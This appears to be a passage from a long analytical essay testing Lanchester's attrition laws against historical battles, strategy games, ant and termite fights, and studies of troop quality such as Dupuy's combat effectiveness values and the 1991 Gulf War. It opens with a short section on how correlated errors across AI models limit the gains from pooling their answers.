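Even a share of 1% means that the ratio of the two sides' quality typically shifts by about 16% from one day to the next. The better side's lead is only 10%, so it is often the worse side on the day. The cap is the same under the square law, because a large battle between equal numbers goes to whichever side is better on the day. Adding units to both sides can't raise the cap, but a bigger edge can. With the same shared luck, a side that is 30% better can win about 95% of the time.

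In Liang and Zhong's model, luck does not fade as armies grow. They found that the attacker's chance of winning was the same at any army size, as long as the ratio between the armies stayed fixed. This is because the noise in their equations grows in proportion to the armies. They derive the noise from independent casualties, but they apply the whole army's loss rate to each soldier, and truly independent casualties would produce much less noise. Their equations therefore fit armies whose soldiers share the same luck better than armies whose casualties are independent.

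### Shared errors in AI systems

Nobody can rerun a battle to measure how much of its luck was shared, but researchers can measure shared errors in AI models by giving many models the same questions. The correlations they find are far above 1%. Turkmen and colleagues tested 12 models on medical questions and estimated an average correlation of 0.55, measured the same way as ρ. Their best combination of five models was wrong 16.3% of the time, only slightly less often than the best single model, at about 17%.

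Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) pooled the answers of 15 small models to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. If the models' biases had been independent, pooling would have shrunk them by a factor of 3.87, but it did not shrink them at all.

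These are errors in answering questions, and AI agents' luck in contests against people may be less correlated. If it is similarly correlated, a thousand copies of a slightly better agent would be much less certain to win than a thousand independent agents of the same ability. Using different models would help somewhat, since Turkmen and colleagues found lower correlations between models from different developers than between models from the same developer. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so this diversity may shrink as models improve.

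## Tests of the attrition laws against battles, simulations and animals

When two armies of equal size fight to the finish, one with a 10% edge in quality can end with three-tenths of its force or less than a tenth, depending on the numbers exponent. The exponent in real combat can only be found from records and experiments. Since 1954, analysts have fitted Lanchester's equations to several campaigns, and the fitted exponents range from slightly above 2 to below 0. Experiments with computer-game armies and fighting insects are easier to interpret because the experimenter knows the numbers and the terrain.

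### Iwo Jima

In 1954 J. H. Engel made the first test of the square law against day-by-day figures, using the battle of Iwo Jima. American forces had landed on the fortified island in February 1945, and its 21,500 Japanese defenders fought almost to the last man. Engel had daily casualty figures for the Americans but only starting and final numbers for the Japanese. He therefore chose values for the two sides' quality that matched their total losses, and used the square law to calculate the Japanese numbers in between. Judging by eye, he found that his curve for American strength lay close to the recorded figures.

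Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima Data*, repeated the exercise with a computer. Engel's curve had an R² of 0.994, meaning it accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the data. Stymfal then tried about a hundred values each of p and q, the powers on the numbers of shooters and targets. The best fit, p = 1.05 and q = 0, gives a numbers exponent of 2.05, almost exactly the square law's 2.

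This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because much less plausible models score nearly as well. The linear law reaches 0.90, and the logarithmic law, under which an army's losses depend only on its own size, reaches 0.94. In the logarithmic fit, the Americans lose about 1.1% of their men every day, whether 20,000 or 200 Japanese are left.

One reason is that Stymfal compared running totals of American troops, which smooth out the daily ups and downs. The totals also include reinforcements of 6,000 and 13,000 men, which every model uses as inputs. The other reason is that the Japanese record is missing between the first day and the last, so each model can use whatever Japanese numbers best explain the American losses. Stymfal thinks daily Japanese figures would probably change the results drastically.

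The choice of law also changes the estimate of how effective each soldier was. Under the best square-law fit, each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American, which is believable for men firing from caves and concrete shelters. Under the best linear-law fit, they were equally effective, because each side lost about 21,000 men (counting the American wounded). Since the same data are compatible with both a fivefold advantage and no advantage, they can't be used to detect a 10% edge.

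### Sixty engagements in Italy

Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, examined sixty engagements from the Italian campaign of 1943–44, most of which lasted two or three days. She expected the equations to fit these better than a single long battle, because troops in a short engagement spend more of the time fighting.

Her test compares the ratio of the two sides' losses with the ratio of their numbers. Under the square law, doubling a side's numbers doubles its enemy's losses relative to its own, so a graph of the logarithms has a slope of 1. Under the linear law numbers don't affect the exchange ratio, and the slope is 0. (Fain's text gives these two values the other way round, which does not agree with her equation.)

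She found a slope of −0.59, meaning that a side with twice the enemy's numbers lost about 1.5 times as many men per enemy casualty as it would have at equal numbers. The numbers exponent is one more than the slope, or 0.41. An earlier analyst, D. Willard, also found negative slopes, between −0.27 and −0.87, in battles fought from 1618 to 1905.

The negative slope may arise because commanders send large forces against strong positions, so that the larger side often has the harder task. This is likelier than the literal reading, that soldiers become deadlier as their comrades fall. Fain's next result gives this explanation some support. When she replaced the headcounts with scores for combat power, which accounted for weapons, terrain, weather, defensive posture and sometimes morale, the slope rose to +0.47, about midway between the two laws. But those scores involve a good deal of judgement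 about quality, so the result no longer isolates the effect of numbers. The original data were also so scattered that a line sloping the other way would have fitted almost as well.

Fain learned more by sorting the engagements by how the defenders were placed. In attacks on fortified positions, the square law fitted the attackers' losses better, and the linear law fitted the defenders'. That makes sense if the defenders could see their targets while the attackers knew only roughly where to fire. Iwo Jima was a battle of this kind, and Engel's daily figures covered only the attackers, so he may have confirmed the square law for just one side. Fain was right to call her conclusions very tentative, because the pattern reversed when the defences were weaker.

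### Korea, the Ardennes, Kursk and the Battle of Britain

D. S. Hartley and Robert Helmbold tested the square law on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War, using manpower figures to explain American casualties. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) reports that the law did not fit when they held quality constant throughout the campaign, but fit better when they treated the campaign as three successive battles of about a week each. They concluded that the square law was not a proven rule of attrition, but that analysts could not completely discount it.

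Two databases, finished in 1989 and 1996, gave researchers daily figures for both sides in the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 and the Battle of Kursk in July 1943. Jerome Bracken used ten of the 33 days available for the Ardennes. He combined soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one weighted total for each side, then searched a grid of parameter values and found that the linear law fit best.

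Ronald Fricker reanalyzed the same campaign in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), using data from every day and adding air sorties. He fitted the equations by regression and found that neither of Lanchester's laws fitted. According to Stymfal, Fricker's best fit had p = 0 and q = 3, so an army's losses rose with the cube of its own size and did not depend on the enemy's. This gives a numbers exponent of −2, which would mean that an army gets weaker as it grows, whereas Bracken had found an exponent of 1 for the same campaign.

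Dinges suspected that part of the trouble lay in counting units that weren't fighting. The Kursk database made it possible to separate them, and all his models fitted best when he included only units in action. These are his results for those units, with the numbers exponent worked out from p and q:

| Model or method | p | q | Numbers exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.29 |
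| Linear law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Bracken's grid search | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Regression | 0.57 | 1.69 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
| Regression with optimised weapon weights | 0.53 | 1.59 | −0.06 | 0.57 |

The linear law does best, and Dinges regarded this as one of the few cases in which a basic Lanchester law fits a real battle. The logarithmic law is not far behind, though, and under that law numbers don't count towards fighting strength at all. (These R² values are for casualties rather than running totals of troops, so they are a harder test than Stymfal's.)

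Lanchester meant his theory for combat in the air, where pilots can see what they are shooting at. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, fitted it to daily sorties and losses from 14 August to 30 October 1940. In the fitted formulas, British losses rose with the number of German sorties to the power 1.2 and German losses rose with the number of German sorties to the power 0.9, while the number of British sorties did not appear in either formula.

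Doubling the number of German sorties multiplied British losses by about 2.3 and German losses by about 1.9, so busy days favoured the Luftwaffe. The square law requires the ratio of losses to depend on the ratio of sorties, but there was no significant dependence. The Germans chose when and how heavily to attack, which may be why the number of German sorties alone predicts how much fighting there was on a given day.

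### Why different exponents fit the same battle

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that many versions of the equations fit each battle about equally well, and none fit very well. Turkes had earlier plotted the total error at Kursk for every combination of p and q. The error barely changed near its minimum, so small changes in how a researcher handled the data could greatly change the best-fitting values of p and q.

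The surface is flat because armies in a campaign change size slowly, while their losses vary widely from day to day. Suppose an army grows by 10%. The losses it inflicts should rise by 10% if they are proportional to its numbers, by 21% if they are proportional to the square, and not at all if numbers don't matter. To tell these apart, an analyst needs daily losses that are steady to within a few per cent. At Iwo Jima the Americans lost 1,118 men on one day and 204 on the next, although their force had shrunk by less than 2%.

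The estimate of quality also masks errors in the exponent. If a model gives too much weight to numbers, fitting it to the data lowers the estimated damage each man does, so the predicted losses are still about right. In Dinges's fits for Kursk, for example, one side's soldiers were 3.5 times as effective as the other's under the linear law and 2.4 times as effective under the square law.

The fitting method also affects the results. In Dinges's table, the linear law scores higher than the regressions in which p and q could take any values, including those of the linear law. The regressions minimised errors in the logarithms of casualties, and the best fit to the logarithms need not be the best fit to the casualties.

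Lucas and Turkes concluded that it does not matter which basic law an analyst uses, since they all give about the same result with suitable coefficients. That is true of a battle whose numbers are already known, but the choice matters when predicting a different battle, because doubling an army quadruples its strength under the square law and adds nothing under the logarithmic law.

### When quality counts for more than numbers

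Hartley also fitted a wide range of battles together, and MacKay gives the result as p = 0.45 and q = 0.75. Doubling an army's size then raises its own losses by 68%, while doubling the enemy's size raises them by 37%. The numbers exponent is 1 + 0.45 − 0.75 = 0.7. Because this is below 1, an advantage in quality is worth more than the same advantage in numbers. An army facing twice its numbers needs to be 1.6 times as good to draw, rather than four times as good under the square law.

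A low exponent makes quality matter more in deciding who wins, but it also makes the victory less lopsided. If 1,000 men with a 10% edge fight 1,000 opponents to the finish, an exponent of 0.7 leaves them about 33 survivors. Their exchange ratio worsens as they pull ahead, and by the time they outnumber the enemy two to one, they are losing more men than they kill. Under the square law, the ratio would instead improve as they pull ahead.

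Studies of whole battles from earlier centuries reached similar results. Rubio-Campillo (2016), in *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, compared four models on more than a thousand battles from 1620 to 1905. He simulated each battle with its real starting numbers and a random quality ratio, then kept the settings whose results came closest to the recorded casualties. A version of the logarithmic law in which both armies tire during the battle clearly did better than the linear, square and ordinary logarithmic laws. Charles Allen had tested a similar set of 1,080 battles and found that the logarithmic law did better than either of Lanchester's.

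These exponents probably don't describe how soldiers kill each other. An exponent of 0.7 would mean that a general could make his army 23% stronger by cutting it in half and sending in the halves one after the other, whereas armies have learned to concentrate their forces. A large army usually has more idle men, and counting them makes its numbers look less useful than they are. Commanders also tend to withdraw after heavy losses. If they give up after losing a certain share of their men, casualties will be proportional to an army's own size however the fighting went, as the logarithmic law predicts.

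### The dispute over validation

In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed*, its director, Christopher Lawrence, lists nine tests of the equations since 1975, including those by Fain, Hartley and Helmbold, Bracken, Fricker, Dinges, and Lucas and Turkes. The institute compiled much of the data behind these tests. Lawrence argues that none of them established the square law and that none really established the linear law either. He concludes that the equations have been "found wanting" for land warfare.

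Lawrence's list leaves out Engel, whose test came earlier, and counts Dinges's linear-law fit as a failure. Lawrence also says that Lanchester did not think the equations applied to ground combat, although Lanchester worked through examples with riflemen and machine-gunners. These objections don't make the laws useful for forecasting campaigns, because the best model of one battle, fitted after the event, had an R² of 0.62, which is a weak basis for predicting the next battle.

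In 2005, MacKay had offered an explanation for the poor fits. His equations describe constant slaughter without tactics, and nobody keeps accurate daily records during such fighting. Good records are more likely to cover a series of separate small engagements, which the model was never meant to treat as one battle.

Daily totals can hide the square law when part of an army isn't fighting. Suppose 2,000 men face 1,000 in ten separate clashes, each with 100 men on each side, while the larger army's other 1,000 wait. Even if every clash follows the square law, the extra men don't improve the larger army's exchange ratio. An analyst who saw only those totals would conclude that numbers count as they do under the linear law. Dinges's better results for units in action support MacKay's argument, as do the better fits Hartley and Helmbold got by dividing their campaign. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics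 with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* reports the same improvement after splitting Kursk into stages.

If MacKay is right that the equations apply only to fighting that nobody can record, however, battle records can neither confirm nor refute them. He also thinks such models are of little use for forecasting a particular battle, because the fitted exponents vary so much. Testing whether the mechanism works at all requires fights in which the conditions are known.

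### StarCraft

StarCraft is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time. A program that plays it has to judge many times a game whether to attack or retreat. In *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015) gave one such program a version of Lanchester's equations. They rated each unit's quality as the rate at which it deals damage multiplied by the damage it can absorb, and let the exponent on the number of units vary.

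In simulated battles between random armies of seven unit types, an exponent of about 1.56 worked best. The researchers argue that what separates the two laws is how quickly a soldier can find a new target, rather than range. A marine with a gun can switch targets at once, while a swordsman has to walk to the next enemy. One would expect an exponent between 1 and 2 for armies that contain both kinds of unit.

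The model correctly predicted the winner in 89.8% of 500 new battles after training on ten battles, and in 93.2% after training on 500. An earlier model, which treated ten marines as exactly ten times as strong as one, was right in 83.0% and 91.2%. Part of the improvement came from starting with sensible estimates of each unit's strength. Random armies are also often unequal, so these scores don't measure how well the equations predict fights in which one side is only slightly better.

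The equations also helped in real games, where the terrain and the enemy's tactics varied. The researchers' program played 200 games against each of six opponents. It won 60.8% of them when it used simulations to decide whether to attack, 63.9% with the Lanchester formula, and 69.7% once it had estimated unit strengths separately for each opponent. These separate estimates raised its win rate against MooseBot from 69% to 93%. They added almost nothing against IceBot, which hid its soldiers in bunkers, so the program could not tell how many it was facing.

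In *Learning Combat Outcomes in Creative Assembly's Total War*, Kwan and Cakmak modeled combat in another strategy game. They trained their model on the results of one-against-one match-ups between units, as an alternative to hand-written rules. Their employer designed the game and could inspect every combat rule, but still found it worthwhile to learn the outcomes from examples.

### Ants and termites

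Biologists have applied the square law to social insects since 1993. It seemed to explain why army ants rely on large numbers of small workers and why invasive ants tend to be smaller than their relatives. But Cerny and colleagues (2018) point out that studies of dominance between species had tested only consequences like these, not the laws themselves. Small ants might succeed for many other reasons.

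Clifton and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, staged 27 battles between termite colonies in laboratory dishes, with 40 workers against 10 or 25 against 25. The larger side had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. In video recordings, each termite killed more effectively when nestmates were near, so extra numbers improved individual fighters as well as adding more of them. The recordings did not show the mechanism Lanchester had assumed.

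Terrain affects how many weak soldiers a few strong ones can defeat. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, began by testing this in the video game Age of Empires II. According to *Ant warfare*, their own account of the work, a small force of Teutonic Knights could defeat up to 50 Two-Handed Swordsmen on open ground. Where barriers of water funnelled the attackers, nine Knights could defeat up to 70.

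If there were nine Knights in both cases, the break-even odds rose from about 5.6 to one to about 7.8 to one. The Knights were no better than before, so the numbers exponent must have fallen by about a sixth, for example from 2 on open ground to about 1.7. Barriers weakened the advantage of numbers but did not turn the battle into a series of duels.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with real animals. Australian meat ants always beat the much smaller Argentine ants one on one. Groups of 20 meat ants fought up to 200 Argentine ants in bare plastic containers or in containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips. Lymbery and colleagues suggest this may help explain why small invasive ants do well on disturbed land, where people have cleared the undergrowth and debris that would protect a stronger native species.

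Numbers may matter little until the larger side has enough fighters for several to attack one opponent. In *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014) pitted an ant species that is stronger in duels against a more aggressive one that attacks in groups. As many as three of the aggressive ants would grip a single opponent. The researchers ran five battles at each of seven starting ratios. With ten ants on each side, the stronger species lost 2.4 ants on average and the cooperative species 6.4. When five of the stronger ants faced 13 opponents, they still killed three for every one they lost. Against 15, they lost 3.6 on average and killed only 2.4. Five battles per ratio are too few to locate the turning point precisely, but no single exponent would produce such an abrupt change.

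Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, explain why quality may count for more among animals than among riflemen. A stronger ant is both better at killing and harder to kill, while a better rifle only makes its owner better at killing. If strength helps equally with killing and surviving, quality enters the formula squared. With a numbers exponent of 1, the members of a group facing twice its numbers would then need to be only about 1.4 times as strong as their opponents to draw. Attackers also have limited room around a single opponent, so the tenth adds less than the second.

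Field studies of mammals find that both quality and numbers matter. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) examined 19 years of fights between groups of wild banded mongooses and found that the number of males and the age of the oldest male most strongly influenced which group won. The review in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* finds that larger animal groups usually win. Vervet monkeys are an exception, apparently because their larger groups spread out more, and scattered groups are less likely to win.

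### A small edge when the exponent is uncertain

The evidence does not establish a single exponent, so the table shows how much the result of a battle changes across the plausible range. The battle is 1,000 against 1,000, fought to the finish, and one side has a 10% edge in quality. The last column gives the number of extra enemies that would cancel that edge.

| Numbers exponent | Where it comes from | Survivors on the better side | Extra enemies needed to draw |
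|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Square law, close to the best fit at Iwo Jima | about 300 | 49 |
| 1.56 | StarCraft simulations | 215 | 63 |
| 1 | Linear law, best of the basic laws at Kursk | 91 | 100 |
| 0.7 | Hartley's range of battles | 33 | 146 |
| 0.41 | Fain's sixty engagements | 3 | 265 |

The better side wins in every row of the table, and its edge is worth at least 49 extra men. We can therefore be fairly confident that a small edge in quality helps when numbers are equal and luck plays no part. The margin of victory is far less certain, because it varies a hundredfold across the rows and is large only where modest reinforcements for the losing side would reverse the result.

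Battle records can't show whether a real army had a 10% edge, because assuming a different attrition law changes the estimate of the army's quality by much more than that. The records are better at detecting large differences, but even those estimates depend on how well the analyst has allowed for terrain and for which side was attacking.

For a new contest, it is safer to work out the exponent from the conditions than to borrow one from an old battle. The main conditions are how many units can reach the enemy at once and how quickly they can find new targets, but the number of parties fighting also matters. In *Cybernetic combatants*, Fea and colleagues (2020) gave some computer-controlled fighters in a war game extra fighting power. This gave them a large advantage in duels, which shrank as more combatants joined the battle.

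## How much better the better armies were

Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel who became a military historian, spent decades trying to measure differences in troop quality large enough to show up in battle records. He estimated that German troops in Italy in 1943 and 1944 were 20% to 30% better than the British and American troops who drove them back. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition destroyed whole Iraqi brigades while losing very few of its own soldiers. The coalition's soldiers were better, but skill was only one of its advantages.

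### Dupuy's combat effectiveness values

Dupuy predicted the result of each battle without allowing for the quality of the troops, then attributed the error to that quality. His Quantified Judgment Model scores the firepower of each side's weapons and adjusts the totals for terrain, weather, mobility and defensive posture. The ratio of the two totals is the expected result. His researchers measured the actual result by combining scores for the casualties each side inflicted, the ground it gained, and how far it accomplished its mission. A side's combat effectiveness value, or CEV, is essentially the actual result divided by the expected one.

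Suppose the attackers have 1.3 times the defenders' combat power, but the fight ends in a draw. The defenders fought 1.3 times as well as expected from their weapons and position, so their CEV is 1.3.

Zetterling (1997), in *CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943*, gives the original combat effectiveness value (CEV) for the Germans in Italy as 1.2 to 1.3. In a comment on Lawrence's *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* (2020), a reader quotes Dupuy's simpler claim that, man for man, German ground soldiers inflicted casualties at about a 50% higher rate than they suffered them. Dupuy's model also rated the Germans above the Red Army, based on far fewer engagements, and the Israelis above their enemies. Zetterling notes that these two results met much less opposition.

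The method's weakness is that a CEV absorbs every error in the rest of the model. If Dupuy overrated the defenders' guns, he expected too much of the defenders and so underrated their troops. Putting a battle's own CEV back into the model reproduces the result whether or not the troops were better, so a fair test uses CEVs from past battles to predict new ones. Dupuy published a casualty forecast for the Gulf War, but *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) reports that every published forecast was at least three times too high.

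The mission score is also hard to interpret, because success depends partly on whether the orders were realistic. The US 36th Infantry Division failed to cross the Rapido river in Italy, but Zetterling doubts that the task was feasible. German units in Belorussia in 1944 regularly received impossible missions. A low score in such cases may reflect the general's judgement more than the soldiers' ability.

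### The argument over the Italian figures

Zetterling checked the Italian data against German archives and found that Dupuy's researchers had credited the Germans with about twice as much artillery as they had. For three simultaneous engagements near Salerno in September 1943, the database listed one armoured division as supported by 100 heavy guns and rocket launchers from outside the division. A map in the archives showed only one such artillery unit south of Rome. The Germans had achieved their results with fewer guns than Dupuy thought, so Zetterling raised their CEV to between 1.4 and 1.5. He cautioned that nearly all the German divisions there were mechanised or parachute troops, who may have been better than the rest of the army.

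Christopher Lawrence of the Dupuy Institute provisionally accepted this correction but added another that works against the Germans. German reports left out lightly wounded men who returned to duty from their division's aid station, while British and American reports included them. The Germans usually reported three or four wounded for each man killed, and the Allies four or five. Lawrence estimated that German casualty figures should be 20% to 25% higher to be comparable with Allied ones, and said that Dupuy's organisation had never made the adjustment.

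If the adjustment applies in full to Dupuy's 50% figure, the German advantage in casualties shrinks to 20–25%. The adjustment lowers the CEV by less, because casualties are only one of the three scores. *Differing views of Overlord* (Anderson, 2020) describes a later recheck of the same data, which found that the researchers had also overstated British casualties in some cases.

The value of defensive positions is harder to settle. Dupuy's team set it by professional judgement, apparently before discovering that the Germans seemed to be better. Since the Germans in Italy were mostly defending, too high a value would make some of their skill look like an effect of their positions. Zetterling found some evidence of this in the German CEV, which tended to be higher when they attacked.

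These corrections are about as large as the edge itself. The Germans still come out ahead in Italy, probably by 20% to 50%, but a more precise figure would mean little. For other campaigns, historians don't even agree on which side was better. Copp (2017), in *21st Army Group in Normandy*, argues that historians have vastly overrated German effectiveness there and greatly underrated the British and Canadians.

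An edge of this size did not win the Italian campaign for the Germans. In Dupuy's model, an enemy with 30% more firepower cancels a CEV of 1.3. The Allies made 47 of the 60 attacks in Fain's sample from Italy, and most attackers had between 1.5 and 4 times the defenders' numbers. Attackers won 34 of the engagements and defenders won 23. The German edge increased Allied losses during the advance, but the Allies could absorb them.

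### The lopsided war of 1991

In *Technology And The Human Factor In War*, an essay the Dupuy Institute posted in 2018, Dupuy describes two explanations for the result of the Gulf War. "Technocrats" credit stealth aircraft, guided missiles and electronics. "Humanists" accept that these helped, but think better training and skill mattered more. Stephen Biddle, an American defence analyst, argued in 1996 that neither technology nor skill alone could explain the result.

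He wanted to explain why the Coalition lost so few troops, because nobody had doubted that it would win. It sent 795,000 troops and lost 240, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel lost more than ten times as large a share of its army in the Six-Day War of 1967, a famously one-sided victory. In the heaviest fighting of 1991, one American corps destroyed up to 2,574 Iraqi tanks and troop carriers and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

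Biddle found evidence against each of the simple explanations. Six weeks of bombing had not eliminated the Iraqi army, since about 2,000 tanks survived and at least 600 of them fought back. Advanced tanks can't have been essential, because the US Marines mostly had 1960s tanks without heat-sensing sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army did. The Coalition also did not always outnumber the Iraqis. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of about the same size in prepared positions and destroyed its armour in 40 minutes without any American casualties.

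Poor Iraqi skill explains more, but Biddle doubted that it was enough. The British in North Africa in 1941 and the Israelis in 1967 had also faced much weaker opponents, yet their loss rates were at least ten times higher than the Coalition's in 1991. He concluded that modern weapons had made the same mistakes far more damaging. An attacker with a light machine gun must be within 100 metres to exploit a badly hidden position, whereas an American tank in 1991 could do so from 3,000 metres.

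### The battle of 73 Easting

The battle that Biddle studied most closely took place in nearly featureless desert on 26 February 1991. Three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment were scouting through a sandstorm when they ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best force. The leading troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley fighting vehicles, destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end, the Americans had destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one Bradley and one of its crew to Iraqi fire.

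The Iraqis fought back and even counterattacked, but they had made two basic mistakes. They had piled loose sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles could not stop a tank shell, and they were the only landmarks on a flat plain. Their outposts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of bombing, the crews had learned to leave their vehicles and take shelter when they heard explosions, so many of the tanks were empty when the Americans opened fire.

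Because researchers had reconstructed the battle minute by minute, the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army could refight it on a computer with one thing changed at a time. Biddle reports these American losses, from a force that had 68 armoured vehicles in the real battle:

| Simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
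| Iraqis get a warning but stay behind sand piles | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in and get a warning | almost 50 |
| Americans have no heat-sensing sights | 16 |
| No such sights, and Iraqis get a warning | 39 |
| No such sights and no control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out instead of together | more than 25 |

Correcting both mistakes also cut Iraqi losses from 86 vehicles to about 30. The exchange ratio fell from 43 to 1 in the Americans' favour to less than 1 to 1, although the Americans had the same weapons and fought just as skilfully as before.

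Each American advantage depended on an Iraqi mistake. Heat-sensing sights let gunners see through a sandstorm but not through solid earth. A properly dug-in tank stays hidden until its own crew sees a target, so the shooting starts at short range, where better sights hardly matter. American control of the air kept Iraqi crews out of their tanks, but a warning would have given them time to climb back in.

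Biddle says that skill and technology multiply each other's effects, which if anything understates the interaction. In the simulation, correcting one Iraqi mistake multiplied American losses by about 2.5, and correcting the other left them unchanged. Simple multiplication would therefore predict about 5 losses with both corrected, but the simulation produced almost 50. Either mistake alone was enough for a disaster, so correcting only one gained the Iraqis almost nothing.

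An army that is nearly as good as its opponent can lose almost as badly as one that is much worse. In his later defence of the article, Biddle explained that the simulated Iraqis had American-level skill except for these two mistakes. They still lost 86 vehicles and destroyed only 2. He suggests that advanced weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little between equally skilled ones.

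Exercises at the US Army's National Training Center in California support him. American units with modern tanks fight a resident force that simulates older Soviet equipment and uses it expertly, and the resident force almost always wins. (It also fights over the same ground in every exercise, which must help.)

### Press, Mahnken and Watts against Biddle

Daryl Press argued that the Coalition had more advantages than it needed, and that either better technology or better skill would have been enough on its own. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, describes the two battles Press relied on. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which suggested that skill was enough. At Wadi al Batin, Iraqi tanks hit American M1A1 tanks at close range but could not penetrate their armour. Press took this to mean that technology would have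 defeated even a skilled defence.

Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were defending or striking an enemy on the move, which is much easier than attacking prepared positions. The Iraqis at Wadi al Batin were unskilled. At least 76 of their tanks scored only 4 to 11 hits in total at point-blank range. They still knocked out four M1A1s, which have thinner armour on the sides and rear than on the front, so a defender who could regularly get shots from the side would have done much more damage.

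Biddle and Press were partly answering different questions. Biddle agreed that superior skill alone had given Israel a one-sided victory in 1967. If "decisive" means lopsided, Press could be right that the Coalition would have won decisively with older weapons. Biddle's evidence is stronger on why the Coalition's losses were a tenth of Israel's.

Biddle also doubted that the Coalition needed better weapons than Iraq's. He suspected that Iraqis with American equipment would have done about as badly if they had used it with no more skill. On this view, the attacker's weapons only had to be good enough to let it exploit the defender's mistakes from long range.

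Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle had based his argument on a simulation of one short battle and neglected air power. They attributed the result instead to "situation awareness", meaning knowledge of who is where and what they are doing, and to friction, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's term for everything that makes simple actions difficult in war. They also thought the bombing had done much to make the Iraqis ineffective.

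Biddle replied that the Iraqi army had shown similar failings in its war with Iran, when it faced no serious threat from the air. That is a good answer about air power, and in any case he had counted air power among the technologies that made Iraqi mistakes so damaging. The objection about relying on one battle is stronger. Biddle drew on the whole war to argue against other explanations, but his figures for how skill and technology combine all come from reruns of 73 Easting. He also thought situation awareness was important, but as a product of skilled people with the right equipment rather than a rival explanation.

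### Training and awareness in the air

Air combat offers better evidence on awareness because engagements are small and analysts can reconstruct them individually. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, counts about 190 North Vietnamese fighters shot down between 1965 and 1973 for 92 American losses, an exchange ratio of about 2 to 1. The ratio shocked the Americans, who remembered much better results in Korea.

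Part of the drop in America's air-to-air kill ratio between the Korean and Vietnam wars came from how the ratio was calculated. The usual 8-to-1 ratio for Korea covers only F-86 Sabre fighters on patrol missions, according to *Why America's Air-to-Air Kill Ratio Dropped So Much During the Vietnam War* (2025). HistoryNet calls the comparison between the two wars unfair for several reasons.

The US Navy responded by founding Topgun, a school where instructors flew aircraft that behaved like the enemy's. Another HistoryNet article says that the Navy's ratio rose to 13 to 1 after Topgun training "and other measures", so the rise is weak evidence of how much the training itself contributed. The sample was also small. Watts counts only 112 engagements, including the Air Force's, in which any aircraft was lost between December 1971 and January 1973. The Korean figures came from nearly 900, by HistoryNet's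 count.

Hankins (2013), in a thesis on the F-4 Phantom fighter in Vietnam, found that Topgun helped but the Air Force's new technology did not, and the Air Force's kill ratio got worse. He also found that a ground radar system, introduced for the last three months of the campaign, improved results more than Topgun had.

Watts's figures suggest that information could matter so much because a faster or more agile aircraft is little help to a pilot who doesn't know he is under attack. In those 112 engagements, 81% of the crews shot down on both sides either did not know they were under attack or found out too late to respond. Erich Hartmann, the German pilot who shot down 352 aircraft in the Second World War, said that 80% of his victims never saw him.

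Large American trials later tested this under controlled conditions. In one from the late 1970s, advanced F-15 and F-14 fighters flew against smaller F-5Es standing in for Soviet MiG-21s, with one to four aircraft on each side. An analyst on the project concluded that human interactions had affected the outcomes five times as much as the ratio of forces or help from ground controllers. In a four-against-four practice run, all eight aircraft were "shot down" in under two minutes.

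In more than 1,200 simulated engagements in the early 1980s, one side had a new radar-guided missile that it could fire from beyond visual range. Watts reports that awareness was still the most important factor in who won, although the side with better equipment had the better exchange ratio overall. Very small differences usually decided individual engagements.

The clearest case of a single advantage producing a large effect was a data link called JTIDS. It shows each pilot where friends and enemies are and which targets the other pilots in the group have chosen. In the Gulf War, F-15s had shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without loss, usually with help from a radar aircraft. When F-15s with JTIDS later flew against F-15s that had a radar aircraft but no JTIDS, they won by at least four to one. Watts expected the advantage to disappear if both sides had the link, and the result to depend again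 on the crews.

### Fighter aces and luck

Exchange ratios for individual pilots look even more lopsided than those for air forces. Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", won 80 victories in the First World War before he died in combat. If each fight had been an even contest, the odds against winning 80 in a row would have been about a million billion billion to one. In *Theory of aces*, Simkin and Roychowdhury asked how much of a record like this was due to skill.

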